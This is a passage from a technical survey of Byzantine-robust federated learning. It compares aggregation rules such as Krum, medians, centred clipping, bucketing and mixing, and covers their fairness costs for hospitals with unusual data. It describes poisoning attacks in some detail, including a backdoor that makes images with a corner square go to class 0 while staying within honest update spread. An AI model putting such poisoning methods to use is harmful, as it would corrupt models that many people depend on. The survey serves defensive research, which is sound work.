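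The same vector also defeats Krum. If z is 1, an attacker's update is about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other, as in the earlier example with a million parameters. That squared distance is 2 in units of the total honest variance, but the attackers all send the same vector, so the distance between them is 0. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, Krum adds up each worker's squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours and picks the worker with the lowest total. An honest worker scores 39 × 2 = 78 and an attacker scores 9 × 0 + 30 × 2 = 60, so Krum picks an attacker. Three attackers are also enough, because Krum then uses 46 neighbours and an attacker scores 88 while an honest worker scores 92.

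Bulyan fails because its selection step concentrates the attackers. If 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine and Krum puts all of them in the selection set, they make up 12 of the 27 workers in the second step. The formula then gives a z of about 1.4, compared with 0.6 for 12 attackers among all 51 workers.

The experiments used 51 workers with similar data. In the main test on CIFAR-10, about 20% of them were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy.

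| Rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The drops must be relative, since an accuracy of 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points. A control run supports this reading. Accuracy was 20.9% when all the workers shifted their parameters by one standard deviation and the server averaged them, which is equivalent to a server using Krum that keeps picking the attackers' update.

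Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. This result doesn't justify using plain averaging, since a single attacker can still move the average to any value. *A Little Is Enough* points out that attackers who don't know the server's rule can assign one worker to break the average and use the others for the subtle attack.

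Attackers can also plant a backdoor while staying within the spread of honest updates. They train the model to respond to a trigger, with a penalty for moving away from the honest mean, and then clip every parameter to within z standard deviations of that mean. With 12 of 51 workers and a z of 0.2, they trained models to assign images with a bright 5 × 5 square in the corner to class 0. On CIFAR-10 this worked on 81% of such images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum. Accuracy on normal images fell to between 52% and 56%, a loss that might not alarm someone training a new model. Under averaging, this version again had little effect, working on 7% of triggered images, but a stronger version on MNIST worked on 100%.

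### An output with the wrong sign

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits a different weakness. Most guarantees limit the distance between the aggregator's output and the honest mean, but when the gradient is small, an output can be close to that mean and still have a negative inner product with it. The paper's attack, inner-product manipulation, aims to produce such an output.

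Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which lies within the honest range, as guaranteed, but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

If attackers are just short of a majority and all send very low values, the median is the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues proved that the median's expected value has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient in that parameter is positive but smaller than the noise's standard deviation divided by √(n − f − 1). With 25 workers and f = 12, that threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, the attack works against gradients of up to 1.67 standard deviations, because the smallest of 13 values lies that far below the mean on average.

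Attackers need the opposite tactic against Krum. It would discard −4, so they send identical small values on the wrong side of zero. In an example from the paper, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then outputs the value with the lowest score. An attacker's score is 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244, and the best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1 even though the honest mean is 0.22.

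Krum's guarantee no longer holds once the gradient is small compared with the noise, so neither example contradicts the earlier proofs. For the same reason, the attack gets easier as the model improves.

Xie and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, starting the attack after training had made some progress. The Byzantine workers sent −ε times the honest mean. With 12 attackers, the median failed for every positive ε they tried. At ε = 0 training got stuck, because with 12 zeros among 25 values the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but worked at ε = 10. The attackers in the original Krum paper sent the reversed gradient multiplied by a large factor, which helps explain why Krum looked safe in 2017. Attackers made up 44% to 48% of the workers in these tests, close to the limit of one half,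 so the results don't show what happens at the 5% or 20% that a designer might expect.

### Why a rule needs a memory

A better single-round filter cannot solve the problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved this in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* for every algorithm whose result is unaffected by reshuffling the workers' names in each round. All the rules described so far belong to this class when workers send plain gradients.

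Two situations show why. In the first, all 100 workers are honest, and each sends a gradient of 1 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise, so the correct output is 0.1. In the second, 80 honest workers always send 0, and 20 Byzantine workers together send as many 1s as chance would have produced in the first, so the correct output is 0. The server receives about ninety 0s and ten 1s in any single round either way, so its output must be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two situations.

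A server that records which worker sent each update can distinguish the two situations by averaging each worker's updates over time. In the first, every worker averages about 0.1. In the second, 80 workers average 0 and the other 20 average 0.5.

The theorem states that for any algorithm that ignores names there is a strongly convex problem on which its final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

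(f/n) · σ²/μ

where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. This is the source of the noise floor of order (f/n)σ² mentioned earlier, and it grows without limit as the loss gets flatter. The proof needs f to be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds, or 32 attackers for a thousand rounds, which gives the attackers enough workers to imitate chance in every round.

Memory of earlier rounds does not help if different workers can be Byzantine in each round, because a worker's identity then carries no information about whether it is Byzantine. The lower bound then applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume that the set of Byzantine workers is fixed, and suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under another name.

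### Momentum at the workers

The simplest memory is a running average that each worker keeps of its own gradients. With a momentum coefficient β between 0 and 1, worker i computes a gradient g on its mini-batch, updates

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · g

and sends mᵢ as its update. The server applies its usual robust rule to these vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with the first experiments on this use of momentum.

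If the gradient changes slowly, the average keeps the signal and loses most of the noise. The weight on a gradient from j rounds ago is (1 − β)βʲ. These weights add up to 1, so a constant bias passes through at full strength. Independent noise shrinks, because its variance depends on the squares of the weights:

variance of mᵢ = (1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

At β = 0.9 this variance is σ²/19, and at β = 0.99 it is σ²/199. The table shows an attacker who shifts a parameter by 1.5 times the original standard deviation, then one who adapts and shifts it by 1.5 times the new, smaller standard deviation.

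| β | Honest standard deviation | Old shift, in new standard deviations | Shift if the attacker adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 6.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 21 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.022 | 67 | 0.034 |

When honest workers send momentum instead of raw gradients, their updates vary less, so an attacker that keeps its shift the same size becomes an obvious outlier. A Byzantine worker can send any vector without computing momentum, so a sensible attacker would shrink its shift to stay hidden. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99, this reduces the damage per round by a factor of 14.

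The cost is delay. With β = 0.99 the average gradient in mᵢ is 99 rounds old, and it describes a model that the server has since changed. Farhadkhani and colleagues split the error accordingly. The honest workers' momentums differ from one another, which a larger β reduces, and their average differs from the current gradient, which a larger β makes worse. Their proof balances the two by setting

β = √(1 − 24γM)

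where γ is the step size and M limits how quickly the gradient changes. Smaller steps allow a longer memory. If γM is 0.001, β is 0.988 and the momentum's variance is 0.6% of σ². Cutting the step size to a tenth cuts the variance to about a tenth as well.

This removes the noise part of the error floor. A longer run uses smaller steps and a larger β, so the honest workers' vectors converge towards each other and leave attackers less and less room. When all honest workers have the same kind of data, the average squared gradient then falls towards zero at a rate of 1/√T. Karimireddy and colleagues' version of the bound is of order

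√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

As in the earlier bound by Shi and colleagues, adding workers shrinks only one of the two terms. Attackers therefore still slow training, but they can no longer prevent it from reaching its goal.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed a rule that uses the past on the server's side. If the workers' vectors change little from one round to the next, the previous output is a good guess at the new one, and the server can limit how far each worker pulls away from it. Centred clipping works as follows:

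1. Start with v, the output of the previous round.
2. For each worker, compute the difference mᵢ − v. If it is longer than a radius τ, shorten it to length τ.
3. Add the average of these differences to v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if desired, and output v. One pass is the default.

In the earlier example, the four honest values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker sends −9. If the previous output is 1 and τ = 0.5, the differences from that output are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −10, and the server shortens the last to −0.5. The differences then average −0.1, so the new output is 0.9. Further passes give 0.88 and 0.876 and settle at 0.875. The remaining error of 0.125 is fτ/(n − f), and it would be the same if the attacker sent −9 million.

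Each pass of centred clipping takes O(nd) operations, and an honest worker with an unusual update keeps some influence. Karimireddy and colleagues showed why this influence matters in a test without attackers, on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Sixteen workers each used one image per mini-batch. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stalled at 75% accuracy because their output reflected only the two most common of the ten classes. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

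The proven guarantee is weak. It covers Byzantine shares (f/n) of up to 10%, and it limits the expected squared error to 4,000 · f/n times the average squared distance between two honest updates, plus a term for a bad starting point. At a 5% share the factor is 200, which makes the bound too loose to predict accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not try to optimise the constants.

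They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine (11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation). Without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* greatly reduced accuracy under every robust rule they tested, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

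Farhadkhani and colleagues object that choosing τ requires a starting point with a known error, as well as knowing the noise in advance. Karimireddy and colleagues found that final accuracy hardly changed for τ between 0.1 and 1,000, but their test doesn't show that a badly chosen τ is safe against an attacker who sends enormous vectors. At 1,000, the rule probably clips almost nothing in a model like theirs and so becomes plain averaging, which subtle attacks harm relatively little.

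### Momentum with other rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that momentum works with a range of aggregation rules. They call a rule resilient if the distance between its output and the honest mean is at most a fixed multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum all qualify. With worker momentum, each brings the gradient arbitrarily close to zero for any f below n/2, provided that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

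The 1,512 experiments, each run five times, covered four attacks and six values of the momentum coefficient β. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 15 on MNIST or 25 on CIFAR-10, every resilient rule shown reached about the same accuracy at β = 0.99 as training without an attack. At β = 0, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* seriously reduced accuracy. A rule that only drops the longest updates failed on CIFAR-10 at both β = 0 and β = 0.99. With centred clipping, β = 0.99 helped against the *A Little Is Enough* attack but made results much worse when attackers trained on wrong labels, although β = 0.9 worked better.

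### Keeping a record of each worker

The server can store what each worker has sent and remove workers whose record is suspicious, instead of having workers average their gradients. An honest worker's deviations mostly cancel, so after T rounds they sum to about √T standard deviations. A worker with a steady bias of 0.3 standard deviations accumulates a bias of 0.3T standard deviations. After 400 rounds, this bias is 120 standard deviations against noise of about 20, so the server can easily detect it.

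Karimireddy and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. The 2018 method by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li achieves optimal rates, but only for convex losses. A 2021 extension by Allen-Zhu and colleagues covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. It guarantees a local minimum, whereas momentum methods guarantee only a point with a small gradient. However, it assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size, which is false even for normally distributed noise.

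In practice, it is hard to decide what to do with a suspected worker. Removing it permanently risks excluding an honest worker. Clearing the list of suspects at regular intervals lets attackers start over each time, and the results are sensitive to the length of the interval. Other methods weight workers by a reputation score, but according to Karimireddy and colleagues, these methods rely on workers to report correct statistics about themselves.

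### Variance reduction

Momentum averages old gradients without adjusting them for the model's movement since then. Variance reduction makes that adjustment. In each round, the worker computes the gradient of the same mini-batch at both the new and the previous model, and uses the difference to update its old estimate:

mᵢ ← g(new) + β · (mᵢ − g(old))

Suppose the loss for a data point a is ½(θ − a)², so its gradient is θ − a, and the data points average 0.5. The model moves from θ = 3 to 2.6, so the true gradient falls from 2.5 to 2.1. The worker's old estimate is 2.5. Its new data point is 1.2, which has a gradient of 1.8 at the old model and 1.4 at the new one. With β = 0.9, plain momentum gives 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 2.39. Variance reduction gives 1.4 + 0.9 × (2.5 − 1.8) = 2.03, which is much closer to 2.1. The data point's noise affects both of its gradients equally here, so it cancels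 when one is subtracted from the other.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, variance reduction makes the squared gradient fall as T^(−2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for momentum. Reducing the squared gradient by a factor of 100 therefore takes 1,000 times as many rounds with variance reduction and 10,000 times as many with momentum. Variance reduction requires two gradient computations per round, and the proof assumes that the loss on each mini-batch is smooth, not just the average loss.

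### What momentum cannot fix

Momentum reduces noise but not the differences between honest workers' data, so those differences become easier to see. Suppose two honest hospitals have true gradients of 1 and −1 for some parameter, each with noise of 3. At β = 0.99 the noise shrinks to 0.21, but the gap of 2 between the hospitals remains. A record of past updates would make each hospital look like an attacker with a steady bias. The κG² part of the error floor therefore remains under every method in this section.

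Momentum also works only if the same workers take part repeatedly, since a phone that takes part once has no past gradients to average. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes a related problem with workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour. When a faulty worker recovers, its average still contains its earlier errors. If a fault left a value 1,000 times too large, the leftover takes 687 honest rounds to shrink to normal size at β = 0.99. Xie and colleagues randomly chose which gradients to corrupt in their experiments, and an attacker who can do that in every round violates the assumption behind worker momentum.

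If the server samples only some workers in each round, attackers may temporarily hold a majority. With 20 Byzantine workers among 100 and a random sample of five, at least three of the five are Byzantine in about 5% of rounds, and one such round can ruin the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) combines variance reduction with clipping to address this. The server clips the differences between successive gradients instead of the gradients themselves. These differences are small when the model moves little, so tight clipping barely affects honest workers' updates while limiting the damage a Byzantine majority can do in one round.

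### Double momentum and Nesterov momentum

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, have each worker compute a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. They proved that the second average roughly halves the variance when β is close to 1. At β = 0.9, for example, the variance falls from 5.3% to 2.6% of σ².

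Halving the variance is a weak argument for the method on its own, because ordinary momentum with β = 0.95 has the same variance and uses gradients of about the same age, 19 rounds old on average compared with 18. The stronger argument is that the second average reduces compression error in Li and colleagues' analysis. This error arises because workers save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of the change in their average. In tests with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, the method converged faster than three earlier compressed methods under four attacks, and a version with variance reduction was faster still. Both versions retain an error floor proportional to κG².

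*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* moves the momentum to the server. The workers send plain gradients and store nothing, which suits devices that come and go. If R is the output of the robust rule, the server computes

z ← βz + R, then θ ← θ − γ(βz + R)

Nesterov momentum gives the newest output more weight than ordinary momentum does. When R stays constant, the effective step grows to γ/(1 − β), or 20 times γ at β = 0.95, so training needs fewer rounds. But the averaging happens after the filter, so the filter still receives the full gradient noise, and the paper's analysis shows that momentum cannot lower the floor set by the aggregation rule.

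Server momentum had an advantage when honest workers' data differed. On CIFAR-10, with 40 workers and attackers sending reversed gradients, applying one form of ordinary momentum at the server rather than at the workers raised accuracy by 5.9 to 6.7 percentage points. Against subtle attacks, the choice of aggregation rule mattered more. In tests on MNIST with Nesterov momentum at the server, accuracy collapsed for Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Of the rules tested, only centred clipping, which starts from its own previous output, reached high accuracy under all four attacks designed to get past robust aggregation.

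## When honest workers have different data

Averaging a worker's gradients over time removes their noise but not the effect of unusual data, and a server that receives only updates can't distinguish unusual data from an attack. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) describe this dilemma in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. A worker whose update looks "weird" may be malicious, in which case the server should ignore the update, or it may be the only worker with a certain kind of data, in which case the update is especially valuable.

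Suppose that ten honest hospitals train a model together. Seven have similar patients and send 0 for some parameter, while three have different patients and send 3. The average is 0.9, but the median and the geometric median are both 0. Krum, set up for f = 1, adds up each hospital's squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. A hospital at 0 scores 9 and a hospital at 3 scores 45, so Krum also outputs 0. All three methods would still output 0 if the three hospitals sent 3 million. For this parameter, the model therefore trains as if those three honest hospitals had never joined.

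Karimireddy and colleagues observed this on MNIST with 20 honest workers. As in their earlier test of centred clipping, each digit was rarer than the one before. This time, however, they split the images among the workers by digit, so larger mini-batches could not solve the problem. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. The coordinate-wise median reached 80.4%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits.

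Attackers can exploit the same weakness without sending anything suspicious. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every Byzantine worker copies the update of the same honest worker. No filter can separate the copies from the original, so that worker's data count several times and the other workers' data have less influence.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' repair mixes the updates before the robust rule compares them:

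1. Shuffle the n updates and divide them into buckets of s, usually two.
2. Average the updates in each bucket.
3. Apply the robust rule to the n/s averages.

The expected squared distance between bucket averages is smaller than that between the original updates by a factor of s, the bucket size. But one Byzantine worker contaminates its whole bucket, so the Byzantine share of the averages can be larger than the share of workers by the same factor. With buckets of two, the median can fail once a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

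To illustrate both effects, suppose one of the ten hospitals is Byzantine and sends −10. Six honest hospitals send 0 and three send 3, so the honest mean is 1 and the plain median is still 0. If the shuffle pairs each 3 with a 0, the bucket averages are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0 and −5, and their median is 1.5. If it pairs two of the 3s together and the third with a 0, the averages are 3, 1.5, 0, 0 and −5, and their median is 0. Of the 945 ways to pair ten hospitals, 360 give an output of 1.5 and 585 give 0. The average output is 0.57, which is closer to the honest mean than the plain median, but in most rounds bucketing does not change the output.

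Bucketing's guarantee holds only on average, over both the random shuffle and the data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with well-chosen bucket sizes, bucketing reduces the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median to order f/n times the spread of the honest updates. Allouah and colleagues object in *Fixing by Mixing* that the shuffle's randomness remains even when workers compute exact gradients, and that an unlucky shuffle weakens the worst-case guarantee.

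Karimireddy and colleagues tested buckets of two on the imbalanced digits and, separately, against the mimic attack with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. Each cell gives the accuracy without and then with bucketing:

| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | Mimic attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 98.8%; 98.7% | 92.7%; 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9%; 93.3% | 37.3%; 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4%; 95.6% | 64.3%; 78.6% |
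| Geometric median | 82.6%; 97.3% | 78.9%; 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8%; 98.8% | 91.5%; 92.6% |

Plain averaging does well here only because neither test includes an extreme update. Centred clipping hardly needs bucketing, because it already lets unusual workers keep some influence.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with groups of similar updates:

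1. For each update, find the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
2. Replace the update with the average of that group.
3. Apply the robust rule to the n mixed updates.

In the example with f = 1, each group has nine members. The nine updates nearest to any honest hospital's are the nine honest ones, so each honest hospital's mixed update is their average, 1. The attacker's group contains its own −10, six 0s and two 3s, which average −0.44. The median of the ten mixed updates is 1, without any shuffling.

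An attacker who knows the rule would send an update closer to the honest ones. If it sends −2.9, it is slightly nearer to 0 than the hospitals at 3 are. Each group around a 0 then includes the attacker and leaves out one of the 3s, so its average drops to 0.34. Seven of the ten mixed updates now equal 0.34, so their median is also 0.34, which is still better than the plain median of 0.

The proof that mixing works follows the same exchange. Let S be the set of honest workers, and let yᵢ be the mixed version of update vᵢ. The group around vᵢ has n − f members, as many as S, so for every Byzantine update in the group exactly one honest update is missing. There are at most f such swaps. A Byzantine update in the group is no farther from vᵢ than the missing honest one, so each swap moves the average by at most 2/(n − f) times the distance from vᵢ to the missing update. Adding up the swaps, squaring,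 and averaging over the honest workers gives

average of ‖yᵢ − mean(S)‖² over S ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · var(S)

If f is a small share of n, the honest workers' mixed updates therefore lie close to the honest mean and to one another. The robust rule's error is at most κ times their new, smaller variance. Combining this error with the distance between the mixed updates' mean and the original honest mean gives Allouah and colleagues' result:

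κ after mixing ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

For a rule whose κ is bounded by a constant, this bound is of order f/n, and no rule can achieve a better order. The bound holds for every input, not just on average. Mixing takes O(n²d) operations, as Krum does.

Because of the constant 8, mixing improves the upper bound on κ only when the share of Byzantine workers is small. For the coordinate-wise median with 100 workers, mixing lowers the bound from 4.1 to 0.4 when f = 1 and from 4.5 to 2.3 when f = 5, but raises it from 7.1 to 16.2 when f = 20. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the bound improves when the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. Above that share, the evidence for mixing comes from experiments.

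### The 2023 experiments

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. They drew each worker's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which leaves most workers with images of only a few digits. The honest workers trained a small neural network for 800 rounds and sent momentum with β = 0.9. The attackers used tuned versions of *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, reversed their updates, flipped the labels on their images, or mimicked an honest worker. Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%. The table shows each rule's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most:

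| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Two of the bucketing results are identical because 17 updates make nine buckets, and a trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest of nine values is the median. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during a run, averaged over five runs, so the figures somewhat overstate every method's accuracy.

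With mixing, no rule fell below 70% under any of the five attacks, whereas every other combination did badly against at least one. The worst case is the right basis for comparison because a designer can't choose the attack. Mixing was not the best choice against every attack, however. The geometric median alone reached 92.0% against *A Little Is Enough*, compared with 81.3% after mixing, and bucketing helped it more than mixing did against reversed updates.

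On CIFAR-10, 2 of the 17 workers were Byzantine and the data were less uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 or 10. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The geometric median with bucketing also ended near 10% when the parameter was 1, the more uneven setting, and barely reached 30% when it was 10. Mixing did much better in both settings. When attackers only flipped labels, bucketing and mixing both worked, but mixing converged faster.

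Wang and colleagues later tested both repairs, bucketing and mixing, on MNIST with 20 workers and found limits to each. The attackers used inner-product manipulation, scaled so that their vectors were longer than the honest ones. Rules with bucketing failed once more than 4 workers were Byzantine, although the same rules without bucketing withstood at least 6. Mixing kept accuracy high with as many as 9 Byzantine workers when half the training data was sorted by digit. But it failed with 6 when more than 80% of the data was sorted, because the groups around honest updates increasingly included attackers' updates.

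### Dropping distant updates, or learning the weights

Centred clipping lets every distant update keep pulling with strength τ. Wang and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard loss in robust statistics that grows linearly for large distances, and that this pull biases the output whenever honest updates differ and the attackers all pull the same way. They replaced it with a truncated-quadratic loss, which is x²/2 for distances x up to τ and stays constant beyond τ. The server starts from a guess v and repeats

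v ← v + (1/n) × the sum of (vᵢ − v) over the updates within distance τ of v

An update farther away than τ has no influence at all. The theory sets the threshold by

τ² = ((n − f)/f) · (‖v − mean(S)‖² + var(S))

In the hospital example with the attacker at −10, the honest mean is 1 and the honest variance is 2, so τ is 4.2 at v = 1. The server keeps the nine honest updates, drops the attacker's, and outputs exactly 1. Centred clipping with the same fixed τ converges to 0.53.

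But the server doesn't know the honest mean or variance. Wang and colleagues estimate them for each parameter from the median and the median distance to that median. Six of the ten hospitals send exactly 0, so both estimates are 0. The server then keeps only those six, and the three unusual hospitals again lose all their influence. Real updates are never this uniform, and on MNIST the estimated threshold worked about as well as the true one. Still, a threshold based on the majority's spread is risky for a minority whose updates fall outside it.

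In tests on MNIST with 7 Byzantine workers out of 20, the method's lowest accuracy under six attacks was 91.5%, compared with 65.0% for the next best rule, a variant of Krum. On CIFAR-10, with 4 Byzantine workers out of 25, its lowest accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 53.3% for the geometric median. The largest gains came against attackers who sent long vectors, which are the easiest to drop. Against *A Little Is Enough* on MNIST, the Huber version of clipping did better, with 94.3%. Both methods have the same upper bound on κ, so the bound does not explain the difference.

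*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, by Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, makes the workers' weights part of the training problem. The method, FedLAW, looks for the model θ and the weights w₁, …, wₙ that minimise

w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number may be above zero. Each round has four steps:

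1. The server sends out the model, collects gradients, and uses the current weights to compute a tentative new model.
2. The workers return their losses and gradients at the tentative model.
3. The server raises the weights of workers whose gradients agree with the rest and lowers those of workers that report high losses. It sets the smallest weights to zero and applies the cap.
4. The server computes the actual new model from the original gradients and the new weights.

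The second exchange doubles the communication per round, though the authors found that faster convergence can offset this. Their experiments used 200 workers, 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, which has no guarantee with that many malicious workers. With very uneven data and reversed gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best alternative.

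One argument for unequal weights is that they make up for labels that become scarce after filtering. However, choosing weights to minimise the total weighted loss can also work against rare data. Suppose that three honest workers have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on the current model, and that the weights must sum to 1 with none above 0.5. The total is lowest with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the worker that the model serves worst contributes nothing to improving it.

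### Who loses influence

Critics of robust aggregation object that it excludes people with rare data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites Touat and colleagues, who showed that standard robust rules may filter out honest workers with statistically rare data, particularly from minority groups. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) shows that three methods for robust training can introduce unfairness.

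In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured the effect on real heart-disease data from four hospitals and skin-lesion data from six centres. All the workers were honest, but the server used rules set up for one attacker. The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy at the worst-served hospital or centre. The skin-lesion figures weight each type of lesion equally.

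| Rule | Heart disease | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 70.9%; 66.6% | 49.6%; 43.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8%; 69.8% | 44.3%; 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 70.1%; 65.8% | 44.2%; 37.8% |
| Krum | too few hospitals | 23.2%; 17.7% |
| MultiKrum | too few hospitals | 48.0%; 36.8% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4%; 70.7% | 49.4%; 43.5% |

On the skin-lesion data, the objection holds for every rule except centred clipping. MultiKrum gave no influence to one centre that had about 10% of the images. But both medians gave the largest centre, which had 53% of the images, less than half of an equal share of influence. The smallest centre gained influence, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median. On the heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, lost influence, but the worst-served hospital did better under the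 coordinate-wise median than under plain averaging. Malkani concludes that the two medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping discount whichever institution sends the most atypical updates, whatever its size.

Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can make results worse. A weighted median gave the Swiss hospital no influence, and the worst hospital's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% for a weighted average. On the skin-lesion data, the centre with 53% of the images determined the weighted median by itself, and accuracy at another centre fell from 74.3% to 43.1%.

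A subtle attack can also reduce accuracy for the worst-served honest workers while barely changing average accuracy. When one hospital in a heart-disease task shifted its updates by one standard deviation, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points with median aggregation but only 0.3 points with plain averaging.

To measure the effect of excluding an institution completely, Malkani trained models without one institution's data and tested them on its patients. Accuracy on those patients fell by up to 34 points for heart disease and 42 for skin lesions. These studies were small and used linear models. The figures for single hospitals are rough, since the Swiss hospital had only 30 patients for training and 16 for testing.

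Robustness and fairness do not always conflict. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) presents a method that trains models to handle unfavourable mixes of data while reducing the influence of suspected outliers. In the paper's experiments, the method raised accuracy for a racial minority group without lowering overall accuracy.

### Personal models, wider tolerance and shared data

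One reply to the objection is to give every worker its own model. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, have worker i minimise

(1 − c) · Lᵢ(θ) + c · (honest loss at θ)

where c is the level of collaboration. At c = 0 the worker learns alone, and at c = 1 it uses the shared model. Since nobody can compute the honest loss exactly, a robust rule supplies an estimate of its gradient.

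They worked out the best c for a simple task in which each worker estimates the mean of its own data. Suppose that each worker has m data points with variance σ², the workers' true means have variance G², and this worker's true mean lies a distance D from the honest average. With many workers, the value of c that minimises their error bound is

c = (σ²/m) / ((1 + κ)σ²/m + D² + κG²)

In the simulations, 100 of 600 workers were typically Byzantine, with σ = 15, m = 20 and G = 2. If the aggregation rule had the lowest possible κ, 0.25, a typical worker with D = 2 should choose c = 0.59. Without attackers, κ could be 0 and c would rise to 0.74. A very unusual worker with D = 10 should choose c = 0.10 and rely almost entirely on its own data. With 150 Byzantine workers, the best c halved the error compared with learning alone.

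Personal models suit a large hospital with unusual patients. They help less at a hospital with 30 patients, which has too little data to learn from on its own. Because they leave the shared model unchanged, they also don't help a patient with a rare condition at a hospital that has never seen it. A worker also has to estimate D before choosing c.

Widening the filter's tolerance keeps rare data in the shared model. Karimireddy and colleagues used a generous clipping radius of 10/(1 − β), and centred clipping matched plain averaging on the imbalanced digits. In Malkani's tests without attackers, centred clipping lowered performance by at most 0.3 points, both on average and at the worst-served site. However, the error that attackers can cause also grows with the radius. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, 5 Byzantine workers out of 20 reduced the accuracy of the Huber version of clipping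 to 9.8% by reversing their updates. The choice of tolerance therefore depends on whether a hostile worker is more likely than an honest one with unusual data. Wide tolerance is easier to defend among a few hospitals that know one another than among anonymous phones.

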